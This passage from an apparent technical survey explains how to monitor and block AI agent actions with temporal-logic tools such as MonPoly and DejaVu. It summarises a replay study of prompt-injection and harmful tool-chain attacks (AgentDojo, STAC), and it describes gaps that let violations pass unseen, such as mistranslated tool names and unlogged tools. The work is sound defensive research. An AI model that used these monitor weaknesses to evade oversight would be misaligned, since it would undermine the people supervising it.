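| counts and chains | at most 50 live copies; consent extends to all descendants | MFOTL with aggregation or recursion |

With slicing, we can write a rule about the order of events as a short pattern or a small state machine, and the monitor does little work per event. MonPoly can also check many of these rules, so using it alone may be simpler if other rules need MFOTL.

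Slicing can handle deadlines if each monitor stores times in local variables. This is easy for the sharing rule, because the monitor only has to compare the time of a share with the time of the last approval. The account rule is harder, because each monitor only receives events about its own account, and there may be none when the 30 days run out. We could add a clock event without data, which belongs to every slice, but then each tick updates every monitor. In MFOTL, the deadline is part of the formula.

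In the reviewer example, the person can be different each time the file is shared. A quantifier in front of the automaton would require the same person every time. If the person were left out, nothing would require the one who approved the file to be the one who is still a reviewer.

Slicing is least suited to counts and chains of copies, because each monitor receives the events for only one binding. A single monitor without parameters can check a limit on all live copies by counting spawn and stop events, but a duplicate record would make the count wrong. Chains have no such workaround. Reger and Rydeheard mention a rule about the order in which a program acquires locks that slicing can't express, because it depends on which locks can be reached from one another through any number of steps. Finding all the descendants of a copy is the same kind of problem, so it needs a recursive definition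 or a root stamp from the launcher.

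## Keeping the monitor's memory bounded as objects accumulate

Suppose an agent creates 10,000 files a day and somebody approves each one. If approvals never expire, a monitor needs a table row for each approved file, or 3.65 million rows after a year. The sharing rule's 24-hour window keeps the table at about 10,000 rows however long the agent runs.

At 100 bytes per row, a table of 3.65 million rows takes 365 MB, which fits on a laptop. But rules with more variables need larger tables. If each approval is for one file and one recipient, and each file goes to ten recipients, the table grows by 36.5 million rows a year. A company that watches 100 such agents with one monitor would need 365 GB for each year of rows.

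In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues prove that, under an additional restriction, their monitor's memory is at most polynomial in the amount of data in the trace so far. The polynomial comes from the size of the monitor's tables. If n different values have occurred, a table with k columns has at most n^k rows, and the formula fixes k. For `once consent(q, p, f)`, k is 3. Limiting the number of values doesn't by itself limit memory, because a monitor waiting for a 30-day deadline also has to store the undecided time points, and any number of them can contain the same few values.

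This bound rules out exponential growth, but n keeps rising as long as the agent creates objects. Basin and colleagues name better algorithms as a goal in their 2017 paper on MonPoly. Some monitors for propositional logics with time intervals already used memory that hardly depends on the rate of events, but it was an open question whether first-order monitors could do the same.

### Dropping old approvals and deleted files

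The simplest remedy is to change the rule so that the monitor can delete old rows. A time window does this but makes the rule stricter. If Ana approves a file on Monday and the agent shares it on Thursday, the monitor reports a violation of the 24-hour rule, although the organisation may have meant the approval to last. A 30-day window would allow this share and need about 300,000 rows. With a window, memory use depends on how fast approvals arrive, so a million approvals in an hour still produce a million rows.

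We can also let an approval last as long as the file does:

`always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → ((not delete(f)) since ∃u. approve(u, f)))`

When the agent deletes a file, the monitor deletes its row. If the agent never keeps more than 2,000 files and users approve only existing files, 2,000 rows are enough. The new rule also requires a fresh approval if the agent deletes report.txt and later recreates it. Deleting rows saves no memory if the agent never deletes files, and if a file disappears without a delete event, its row stays forever. Slicing tools for Java avoid this last problem because the garbage collector notifies them when an object is gone.

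Sometimes it helps to store the opposite set of objects. The rule that a stopped copy never acts again needs a row for every copy that has ever stopped. We can instead require every acting copy to be alive:

`always ∀c. (act(c) → ((not stop(c)) since ∃p. spawn(p, c)))`

If the agent starts 1,000 copies a day but keeps at most 50 alive, then after a year the monitor needs at most 50 rows instead of 365,000. The two rules aren't equivalent, though. The new one forbids actions by any copy without a spawn event, including the main copy c0, so we have to exempt c0 or log a spawn event for it. It also allows a stopped copy to act again if a second spawn event uses the same name.

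### Why some rules need ever more memory

No such rewriting helps with the rule that the agent never uses an identifier twice:

`always ∀f. (create(f) → not previous once create(f))`

To see why, take two traces in which the agent has used different sets of names. Some name, say f7, is in only one of these sets. If the next event is create(f7), it breaks the rule after one trace but not the other, so a monitor that is in the same state after both traces would give the wrong verdict on one of them. The monitor therefore needs a separate state for every possible set of used names. There are infinitely many such sets, so no algorithm can distinguish them all with a fixed amount of memory.

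By the same argument, if the agent has used 3.65 million random 128-bit identifiers, the monitor needs at least about 49 MB to distinguish the possible sets. Storing a 64-bit hash (a short fingerprint) of each identifier instead would take 29 MB. The monitor would still detect every reuse, but it could raise a false alarm if two identifiers had the same hash. With good hashes, the chance of any such collision in the first year is less than one in two million. Hashing approved file names for the sharing rule is riskier, because an unapproved file with the same hash as an approved one would pass.

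A better solution is to change how the system assigns identifiers. If it numbers files in order, we can check that each number is larger than the last:

`always ∀m ∀n. ((create(n) and previous ((not ∃k. create(k)) since create(m))) → m < n)`

Here m is the most recent file before n. With one event per time point, the monitor stores a single row. Increasing numbers can never repeat, but the new rule also forbids some harmless behaviour, such as using number 12 after 15 when 12 is still free.

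### Binary codes and decision diagrams

DejaVu stores sets of values more compactly than tables do. In *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, Havelund, Peled and Ulus explain that DejaVu gives each value a binary code when the value first appears in the trace and records the code in a lookup table. It then represents a set of codes by a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests the bits of a code one at a time and ends at 1 if the code belongs to the set and at 0 if it doesn't. The graph merges identical parts and skips any bit that makes no difference.

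The diagram can save a lot of memory. If files get 20-bit codes in order of appearance, the diagram for the set of the first 524,288 files needs only one test, whether the first bit is 0. An irregular set of the same size needs a much larger diagram. For a binding of several variables, the diagram tests their codes one after the other.

DejaVu keeps two diagrams for each subformula, one for the previous event and one for the current one. "And", "or" and "not" are standard operations on diagrams, and `∃x` removes the tests on the bits of x. To compute `φ since ψ`, DejaVu takes the bindings that satisfy ψ now and adds those that satisfy φ now and satisfied `φ since ψ` at the previous event.

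The code consisting only of ones, such as 11 or 111, stands for all values that have not appeared yet. This lets DejaVu handle negation without MonPoly's restrictions. To compute `not approve(f)`, it swaps the 0 and 1 leaves of the decision diagram for `approve(f)`, so the result includes the code for the infinitely many unseen names. If DejaVu gave that code to an actual file, it could run out of codes for unseen names and wrongly conclude that every possible file has an approval.

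When the codes run out, DejaVu can add a bit to the front of each code. Codes that start with 0 keep their old meaning, and those that start with 1 behave like the old code for unseen values. Our agent's 3.65 million files would need 22 bits.

### Reusing a code

Havelund and Peled, in *BDDs on the Run*, add a way to forget values. DejaVu can reuse a value's code if every stored diagram treats that value exactly like the values it has not seen yet. Their example is a rule that the agent in our examples could also have, under which a program may write only to an open file:

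`∀f. ((∃d. write(f, d)) → ((not close(f)) since open(f)))`

Two bits leave three codes for file names, because 11 stands for unseen names. The table shows how the codes change over their nine events.

| Event | Code of the file | Codes of open files | Free codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(f1) | 10 | 10 | 00, 01 |
| open(f2) | 01 | 10, 01 | 00 |
| open(f3) | 00 | 10, 01, 00 | none |
| close(f1) | 10 | 01, 00 | none |
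| close(f2) | 01 | 00 | none |
| close(f3) | 00 | none | none |
| open(f1) | 10 | 10 | none |
| open(f4) | 01 | 10, 01 | 00 |
| write(f4, 2) | 01 | 10, 01 | 00 |

After the program closes all three files, their codes are still in the lookup table, so f1 gets its old code back when the program reopens it. The file f4 needs a new code, but none is free, so DejaVu looks for codes it can reuse. In the diagram for `(not close(f)) since open(f)`, the code 10 leads to 1 because f1 is open. The codes 00 and 01 lead to 0, as does 11. The program may not write to a closed file or to one that was never opened, so the monitor can discard f2 and f3. It gives 01 to f4 and allows the write event.

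The search for reusable codes has to cover all combinations with the other variables in a subformula, which can be slow. Havelund and Peled therefore recommend running it only periodically or when few codes remain.

Reusing codes doesn't change any verdict, so the rule can stay as it is. If at most N files are open at once, space for N files is enough. But the method helps only if the rule makes values irrelevant. Under a rule with `once approve(u, f)`, DejaVu must always distinguish an approved file from an unseen one, so it can never reuse the approved file's code. The rule against using an identifier twice likewise prevents DejaVu from reusing the code of any name.

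### How fast the diagrams are

In 2017, Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly on traces that began with many opening events, so that the monitors had to store a lot of data. DejaVu used 20 bits per variable.

| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| a user needs a login and an open file for access | 11,006 | 1.9 s | 3.1 s |
| a user needs a login and an open file for access | 1,100,006 | 58,456 s | 36.8 s |
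| a program closes only open files | 110,004 | 7,349 s | 6.3 s |
| items leave a queue in the order they entered | 5,051 | 158 s | 195 s |
| items leave a queue in the order they entered | 10,101 | 1,140 s | error |

On the longest trace, MonPoly took over 16 hours and DejaVu less than a minute. Using 60 bits instead of 20 raised DejaVu's time to 89 seconds, so spare bits add fairly little time here. The queue rule is much harder to check because it compares pairs of items. It also forbids an item from entering twice, so no monitor can check it in bounded memory. With 40 bits, DejaVu ran out of memory on the shorter queue trace.

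A newer tool, *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), uses the same kind of diagram for rules without time limits. In Ulus's tests on logs of about a million messages, Reelay processed between 66,000 and 980,000 messages per second for six such rules and was faster than DejaVu each time. The difference was larger for rules with time limits. Reelay handled all six of these at 150,000 to 180,000 messages per second, while DejaVu failed to finish the two with the longest limits. Reelay has only past operators, so checking that the agent closes every account within 30 days would require reformulating that rule.

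Our agent creates a file every nine seconds on average, so even the lowest of these rates is far higher than it needs. Memory matters more for such an agent, but Ulus compared only processing times.

### One sub-monitor per value

Another way to handle new values is to start a separate monitor for each one. Bauer and colleagues do this with spawning automata, the basis of the sound but incomplete monitor we met earlier. Take the rule that the agent may share a new file only after an approval, leaving out the names of users and recipients:

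`always ∀f: create. ((not share(f)) until approve(f))`

The main automaton treats everything after `always` as a single proposition, so we can build it with the usual method for LTL. The monitor then works like this:

1. At create(f1), the main automaton starts a sub-monitor for the part after the quantifier, with f = f1. If the agent creates three files at once, it starts three sub-monitors, and all of them have to succeed. For an ∃, one success would be enough.
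2. Each sub-monitor reads the current event and all later ones. If its formula contains another quantifier, it starts sub-monitors of its own.
3. At approve(f1), the sub-monitor for f1 has succeeded, and the monitor removes it. If share(f1) comes first, the agent has broken the rule.

The formula also requires somebody to approve each file eventually, but no finite trace can violate that part.

This monitor stores the files that nobody has approved yet, whereas a monitor for `once approve(f)` stores the approved ones. If users approve 99% of the agent's 10,000 daily files, this monitor has 36,500 sub-monitors after a year, while the `once` monitor has about 3.6 million rows. If users approve only 1%, the `once` monitor needs less memory.

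### When a monitor's size doesn't depend on the trace

Bauer and colleagues want monitors to be trace-length independent, which means that a monitor doesn't become less efficient as the trace grows. For LTL, we can always build such a monitor. For a first-order rule, it depends on the rule. Suppose the agent has to scan each new file in the very next event:

`always ∀f: create. next scan(f)`

Every sub-monitor finishes one event after it starts, so the number of sub-monitors depends only on how many files the agent creates at once. Under the approval rule, however, the agent can create any number of files that nobody approves, and the monitor has to store all of them because sharing any one would be a violation.

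If a rule allows a trace-length independent monitor, the one Bauer and colleagues build has size at most O(a^d · 2^c), however long the trace is. Here a is the number of actions in the current event, d is the nesting depth of quantifiers, and c is the number of relevant subformulas and their negations. Bauer and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can determine which rules allow such a monitor.

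They also compared their monitor with formula rewriting, which updates the formula after each event to describe what still has to happen. For each of four formulas, they generated five random traces of 100 events and measured the length of the rewritten formula and the number of automaton states.

The two monitors differed most clearly on a formula that adds a permanent requirement whenever a condition is met. Rewriting added another copy of that requirement each time, while the automata stayed about the same size because equivalent formulas usually produced the same automaton. For two other formulas, the automata were smaller on average, but not substantially smaller in the long run. For the fourth, both monitors grew because they had to remember values until a later event.

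The experiment supports the claim that automata avoid unnecessary growth, but it is small. An automaton state and a formula symbol don't take up the same amount of memory, and we can learn little from 100 events about an agent that runs for months.

### Splitting a log without losing violations

If one machine can't hold all the rows, we can divide them among several. Basin and colleagues describe two large studies with MonPoly. In a study with Nokia, they checked how people and programs used data from a campaign that collected phone locations, calls and text messages. In a study with Google, the logs contained over 26 billion events from two years and took up 0.4 TB, which was 100 times as many events and 50 times as much data as in the Nokia study.

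In *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, Harvan, Basin and colleagues (2013) checked the Google logs, which came from more than 35,000 computers, against rules about system configuration updates and access to sensitive resources. At the 23,000 events per second that MonPoly reached in the comparison with VeriMon, one monitor would have needed about 13 days for the 26 billion events. They instead split the logs into slices and ran a monitor on each, using MapReduce, a framework for parallel computation. Many machines pick out the events that each slice needs in the "map" phase, then monitor the finished slices in the "reduce" phase.

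Unlike the slices in parametric trace slicing, each of these slices can cover thousands of files and keeps the data values, so the monitor can still evaluate a full MFOTL formula. The monitor uses each slice to compute the verdicts for certain values over a certain period. The slice must also contain any other events that affect those verdicts. Together, the slices must cover every combination of a binding and a timestamp.

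We can split the events for the sharing rule by file, with events about files from a to m in one slice and the rest in another. We can also split them by day, but Tuesday's slice must then include Monday's approvals, because an approval on Monday afternoon can permit a share on Tuesday morning. For the rule that the agent closes every account within 30 days, Tuesday's slice must include the close events of the following 30 days.

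Harvan and colleagues require slices to be sound, meaning every violation found in a slice is real, and complete, meaning every real violation appears in at least one slice. If we sent Ana's approvals to one machine and the shares to another, the second machine would report false violations, so the slices would be unsound. If a slice contained a copy's actions but not its stop event, the monitor could miss an action by a stopped copy, so the slices would be incomplete.

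Some rules are hard to split. If the agent may share files only while a reviewer is logged in, every slice needs all the login and logout events. A limit of 50 live copies can't be split by copy, because no single slice would contain the total. Splitting also doesn't reduce the total number of rows, and duplicated events can increase it.

### Parallel monitoring during the run

A live monitor can't sort the whole log first, so it has to split the events as they arrive. *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* reported that existing first-order monitors could handle at most a few thousand events per second, well below Reelay's later results. It presents a program that divides the stream by data values and passes each part to an unmodified copy of MonPoly or DejaVu. The program limits duplication with methods that databases use to divide tables among machines. The experiments showed substantial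 improvements with both tools.

A good division of the stream among machines can become a bad one if the agent's behaviour changes, for example when it stops creating files and starts hundreds of copies. *Adaptive Online First-Order Monitoring*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, presents a monitor that divides the stream again when the frequencies of events change. The machines then have to exchange their stored data. If responsibility for f1 moved to another machine without the record of f1's approval, the next share of f1 would look like a violation.

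We can also parallelise the monitor itself. *TimelyMon* (Reese, Silva and Traytel) turns each operator of the formula into a small program that passes its results to the next. Several workers each run all these programs on a different part of the data. In one test with delayed events, adding a second worker reduced the running time by almost 40%. With a single worker, TimelyMon became slower than MonPoly as the traces grew, but scaled better than VeriMon. It gave the same verdicts as VeriMon in the tests.

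TimelyMon accepts events in any order, provided each has the number and timestamp of its time point. This is useful when copies of an agent run on different machines and their events arrive late, but it makes it harder to delete stored data. For example, the program for "and" stores earlier results from both sides, because a late event may still match one of them. A monitor can safely delete a row only when no late event could still need it. Reese and colleagues tested TimelyMon by looking for unlabelled bots in the live stream of Wikipedia edits, which sets no limit on how late an edit can arrive.

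## Recording an agent's actions so that the rules can be checked

A monitor reads events such as share(f1, bob), but an agent produces tool calls, which are requests to run a program with particular arguments. A recorder, the part of the surrounding software that logs the agent's actions, has to translate these calls into events. Even a monitor proved correct gives wrong verdicts if the recorder names the wrong file or leaves out an event.

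### From tool calls to events

In the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, a recorded tool call has its own identifier and the name of the tool, such as `get_weather`. The recorder also needs the arguments and the result. One call can then produce no event, one event or several:

| What the agent does | Events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| reads notes.txt | none | no rule mentions reading |
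| emails f1 to Bob and Carol | share(f1, bob), share(f1, carol) | each recipient counts separately |
| copies f1 to a new file f3 | create(f3) | the copy is a new object |
| tries to send f1 to Dan, but gets an error | none | Dan received nothing |
| asks Ana whether it may share f1, and she agrees | approve(ana, f1) | the answer is the approval, not the question |

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025), a privacy checker for groups of cooperating agents, automates much of this translation. It creates one event per recipient, so a rule can allow a message to one agent and forbid the same message to another. If a message contains a list of patients, it creates a separate event for each patient. The agents must output their actions as structured data, because extracting actions from free text would cause errors.

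A small mismatch between a formula and the recorded events can make the check give the wrong result. Cui and colleagues had a language model translate an English rule into MFOTL ten times. One of the ten formulas lacked the quotation marks around the name `data_analyst`, so it didn't match the recorded event, and a run that obeyed the rule failed the check.

When a rule counts the items in a list, the recorder should add each item's position in the list to its event. Otherwise, identical events at one time point would merge, as with Alice's two equal withdrawals. For example, in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark where agents serve the customers of a simulated shop or airline, the tool for exchanging goods accepts a list that may contain the same item number twice.

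Approvals are harder to record than actions. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for web agents, gives the agent a tool for asking the user's permission. The request is free text, such as "I'm about to create a new project", so the call has no separate field for the object. For the sharing rule, the tool should have an argument for the file, and the recorder should log an approval only if the user agrees.

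Sometimes the necessary information isn't available. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues used MonPoly on a blockchain platform with more than 1,200 machines. They dropped several draft rules because the developers couldn't log the events needed to check them. Only four of the eight rules they kept can be checked on the live system's logs, which leave out detailed entries to reduce the load.

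The translation also has to keep up with changes to the software. On the Internet Computer, developers changed log messages that they expected only people to read, and the translation program could no longer process them. Basin and colleagues added tests to detect such changes, but they know of no general way to detect when a message's meaning changes but its wording doesn't. For an agent, the worst case is a change that produces no error. If an update renames the email tool and the recorder ignores unrecognized tools, share events stop appearing and the monitor can no longer report violations of the sharing rule. The recorder should therefore raise an alert when it encounters an unrecognized tool.

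### One object with several names

A per-object rule compares identifiers, so it works only if each object has exactly one. File paths don't meet this condition. In the following example, the agent works in the folder `/work` and shares two different files with Bob.

| Time | What happens | Event with the path | Event with a file number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Ana approves `/work/report.pdf` | approve(ana, /work/report.pdf) | approve(ana, 17) |
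| 09:10 | the agent shares `report.pdf` | share(report.pdf, bob) | share(17, bob) |
| 09:20 | the agent renames `salaries.pdf` to `report.pdf`, replacing the old file | none | none |
| 09:30 | the agent shares `/work/report.pdf` | share(/work/report.pdf, bob) | share(23, bob) |

When the log identifies files by path, the monitor gets both shares wrong. At 09:10 it raises a false alarm because `report.pdf` and `/work/report.pdf` are different strings for the same file. At 09:30 it misses a violation because Ana's approval matches the path, although the file there now contains the salaries. When the log identifies files by file number, the monitor allows the first share and reports the second.

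Identifying accounts by name causes similar errors. Suppose the agent opens an account called `tmp`, renames it `billing` and closes it under that name. A monitor that waits for close(tmp) falsely reports a violation after 30 days. If the agent instead leaves `billing` open, then opens and closes a second account called `tmp`, the monitor mistakes that closure for the first account's and misses the violation.

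Operating systems also reuse process numbers. If copy 4711 stops and a new copy gets the same number, the rule that a stopped copy never acts again raises a false alarm when the new copy acts. The error is more dangerous for the rule about consent, which can miss violations because the new copy is treated as having every permission that others gave the old one.

The usual remedy is for the recorder to give each object a number when it first appears, never reuse that number, and keep a table of the object's current names. The process number and start time are normally enough to identify a process. We could also log each renaming as an event and let the rule follow the names, but this would need a recursive definition because a file can be renamed any number of times.

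The table of names should come from a source the agent can't alter. On the Internet Computer, a central registry lists the machines in the network and their addresses. Basin and colleagues use it to match identifiers to addresses. They also use it to determine which machines are members, because a machine's own information may be wrong.

They also had to deal with machines that existed before monitoring began. They query the registry once and put the result at the start of the log. For files, we can log present(f) for every existing file and define "f exists" as

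`((once present(f)) and not once delete(f)) or ((not delete(f)) since create(f))`

To check the sharing rule, a monitor also needs the approvals from the last 24 hours. Otherwise, a monitor that starts at noon wrongly reports a violation when the agent shares a file at 12:05 that Ana approved at 11:50.

A file number identifies the file but not its content, which the agent can change after the approval. If the approval is meant for a particular version, both events can include a hash h of the content:

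`always ∀f ∀r ∀h. (share(f, r, h) → once[0,24h] ∃u. approve(u, f, h))`

Any edit then changes the hash, and the agent needs a new approval.

### Order and time

The policy in τ-bench allows the agent only one tool call at a time, so the calls have an obvious order. When copies of an agent run on several machines, we know the order of calls on each machine but often not across machines. Basin, Gras and colleagues point out in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* that a monitor can't check every possible order, because the number of orders grows exponentially. They instead assume that all machines share a clock, which can be fairly coarse, and merge events with the same timestamp into one time point.

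If the clock counts seconds, a share passes the check even when its approval comes later in the same second. Writing `once[1s,24h]` avoids this by requiring the approval to have an earlier timestamp. This formula occasionally raises a false alarm, when the approval did come first but in the same second.

Events can also reach the monitor late. Basin and colleagues solve this with watermarks. A watermark is a time that a machine sends to indicate that its later messages will contain no events from before that time. The monitor stores each incoming event until every machine's watermark is later than the event's time, and it releases the events in order.

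Suppose machine A reports share(f1, bob) at 10:05, and the latest watermark from machine B is 10:01. B may still report an approval from 10:03, so the monitor has to wait until B's watermark is later than 10:05. If B crashes and sends nothing more, the monitor will wait forever unless someone notices the crash and removes B from the list.

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. In *On Real-Time Monitoring with Imprecise Timestamps*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014) note that monitors for timed rules usually assume precise timestamps, so their correctness is uncertain when clocks are imprecise. They identify classes of formulas for which existing monitors remain useful. For the sharing rule, a safety margin is enough. If measured ages can be wrong by up to five seconds, we can require an approval that appears to be at least five seconds old and at most 24 hours minus five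 seconds old, so that every approval the monitor accepts is actually in time.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In their paper for a November 2026 workshop, Kekatos and colleagues reported how MFOTL rules perform on recordings that other researchers had already published. They translated the recordings into events and checked them with an unmodified copy of MonPoly, without running any agent. The recordings come from three benchmarks:

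- AgentDojo has agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. In some runs, an attacker has planted instructions in the data that the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues mainly used 6,899 runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.
- *STAC* (2025) contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each step looks harmless but the whole chain does damage. Its creators ran every chain to confirm that it works.
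- R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 safe.

Five general rules cover all three benchmarks. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

| Type of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| destroying something | delete, cancel, purge |
| removing a protection | disable, unlock |
| committing money | transfer, pay |
| sending data out | send, share, upload |
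| controlling a device or changing settings | set, execute, adjust |

The translation program assigns each tool a type by looking for certain words in its name. It recognises approvals the same way, from words such as "confirm" and "authorize". The first rule then reports a violation if `destructive(a) and not once approved(a)` is true. The other four rules have the same form.

| Recordings | At least one rule fires | Rate |
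|---|---|---|
| successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The STAC figures count only alarms on the final, harmful step. The AgentDojo figures exclude 96 runs without usable tool calls. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call.

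The rules did poorly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or private information, and the events don't include the text's content. On AgentDojo, the result depends heavily on the task. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, since a bank customer's agent is supposed to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can be used to select runs for human review but shouldn't be used to block actions automatically.

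MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and a program written for the study agreed on the same 347 STAC chains. VeriMon has a correctness proof, and DejaVu uses decision diagrams instead of tables. Their agreement is good evidence that the verdicts follow from the events and the rules, but it can't reveal a mistake in the translation, because all four monitors read the same events.

The translation contained mistakes. The program originally treated any tool name containing `ack` as an approval, to cover "acknowledge". But "slack" also contains `ack`, so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and hid later violations in the same runs. Correcting this error and a smaller one of the same kind raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

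The program also treated `get_most_recent_transactions`, which only reads data, as a payment. Together, all the corrections raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other reasonable ways of assigning types to tools gave detection rates from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign firing rates from 26.0% to 43.9%.

### Why the general rules ignored history

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and the rules fired whenever the agent took a risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. The rules also could not use deadlines, because none of the three benchmarks records timestamps.

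Better translation wouldn't recover the approvals. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user can't approve what the agent later proposes. STAC has several user messages per run, and searching their text for permission finds it in 39 of the 483 chains, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only three.

Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to the database and wait for the user to say yes before making it.

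| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| user messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| runs with an approval before the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Agents changed the database in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so about two fifths of the runs with a change have no recognisable approval before it. Either the agent didn't ask or the search missed the user's answer. A monitor could detect a missing confirmation, but Yao and colleagues note that their scoring can't, because it compares the final database with the correct one and checks what the agent told the user.

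τ-bench has no approval tool, so a recorder would have to find each "yes" in the conversation and work out which change it refers to. The benchmark also contains no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues report no detection rate for it. They suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

### Rules about each payee and recipient

AgentDojo does record who receives a payment or an email, which is enough for rules about individual recipients. Take two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email from an attacker. The three tool names are the same, so a rule about types of action can't distinguish the runs. A rule about the payee p can:

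`transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p)`

Here `known_payee(p)` means that p appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The corresponding rule for office tasks ("workspace" in AgentDojo) fires when the agent emails an address that hasn't appeared in a contact field. Each row of the table covers a single rule, so the rates are lower than for all five rules together.

| Tasks | Rule fires on | Successful attacks | Benign runs |
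|---|---|---|---|
| banking | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| banking | payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| workspace | any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| workspace | emails to unknown addresses | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These improvements amount to five benign banking runs and two benign workspace runs, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The new rules removed alarms from 75 of 700 banking runs and 37 of 1,376 workspace runs, and added no new ones. An exact McNemar test, which compares how often two methods disagree in each direction, gives p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for banking and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for workspace.

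The p-values overstate the evidence. Each new rule is essentially the old one with an extra condition, so it can only remove alarms. The runs also aren't independent, because the pool includes many runs of the same tasks by different models. The ratio of detection to benign firing is more informative, because it shows whether a new rule removes a larger share of false alarms than of real ones. It rose from 1.80 to 2.92 for banking and from 2.79 to 3.61 for workspace.

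The gain also depends on which other rules are active. When Kekatos and colleagues used both new rules alongside the remaining general ones, the share of benign banking and workspace runs with at least one alarm fell from 40.8% to 32.4%. Many benign runs still set off one of the other rules. Detection barely changed, from 80.6% to 79.6%.

### Where a known name comes from

History drawn from text that outsiders can write is unreliable, because a name in that text can pass for an established contact. Kekatos and colleagues therefore trust a value only if it comes from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. Suppose the recorder logs lookup(i) when the agent makes query number i, and answer(i, p) when the answer to that query contains payee p. The rule becomes

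`transfer(p) and not once ∃i. (answer(i, p) and once lookup(i))`

Kekatos and colleagues require the answer to come directly after the lookup. Matching the answer to its lookup by the number i also works when other events come in between, provided the surrounding software assigns the numbers. A lookup must be a query to a trusted source, such as the bank's list of past payees, so a call that reads the inbox doesn't count.

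On the recorded runs, the stricter condition left detection and false alarms unchanged, and it withstood all the attacks in the study. It does not protect against false data returned by the bank's own tool.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. Here is how we might fill them in when copy c2 shares f1 with Bob:

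| Field | Example | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Monday 10:00:00 | the 24-hour limit |
| `actor` | c2 | rules about what a copy may do |
| `tool` | send_email | checking the translation |
| `action` | share | the name of the event |
| `object` | file 17 | matching the share to an approval |
| `recipient` | bob | rules about who may receive a file |
| `source` | answer to lookup 8 | where Bob's address came from |
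| `approval_id` | approval 5 | finding the approval that covers this share |
| `session_id` | session 3 | linking the actions that one request caused |
| `state_before` | private | checking what changed |
| `state_after` | shared | checking what changed |
| `trust_domain` | company directory | deciding whether to trust the source |

The three attack benchmarks record the tool and action, and in some runs the object and recipient. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the other fields would be easy to add, because the software that runs the agent has the information when it makes the call. But an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

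The fields also cover most of our other events. For example, in spawn(p, c), the actor is p and the object is c. For an agent that creates many objects, it would help to add a position number and a field for the root process. The position number would give events with the same timestamp a definite order, and the root field would allow limits on a whole family of copies without recursion.

### What the replay left untested

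The study replayed old recordings, so it doesn't show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked one of its actions. The agent might ask for approval, give up or try another tool, so the share of benign runs with an alarm, 29.3%, is only a rough guide to how many tasks would fail. That figure is also based on just 123 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%.

Kekatos and colleagues could test timed rules only on logs that they wrote themselves. In one log, MonPoly correctly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation when the same export was made after 48 hours. This test shows that MonPoly handles the deadline as intended, but it doesn't measure how often real agents miss deadlines. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also used MonPoly to check simulated agent missions. MonPoly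 reported six violations, each caused by an attack that the violated rule was written to detect. DejaVu could check only the rules without time limits.

The study also did not test an agent that creates large numbers of objects. In its speed test, MonPoly processed over 400,000 events per second and needed at most 14 MB of memory, but the largest STAC log was the original repeated 50 times. An agent that creates 10,000 files a day would keep adding new names, and the recorder would have to identify each one correctly.

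## Blocking a forbidden action before it happens

By the time a monitor reports that the agent sent Bob an unapproved file, Bob already has the file. Preventing this requires an enforcer, a program that is notified of an action before it happens and has some control over it. How much control the enforcer needs depends on the rule.

### Events an enforcer can suppress, cause or only observe

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, call an event observable if the system reports it to the enforcer, suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it, and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. These properties depend on how engineers build the system. Sharing is suppressable if the sending tool always asks the enforcer first, and deletion is causable if the file system accepts the enforcer's commands. For our agent, a reasonable arrangement would be:

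| Event | The enforcer can | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| share(f, r) | suppress it | the sending tool waits for permission |
| spawn(p, c) | suppress it | only the launcher can start copies |
| stop(c) | cause it | the launcher can end a copy, but nothing can prevent a crash |
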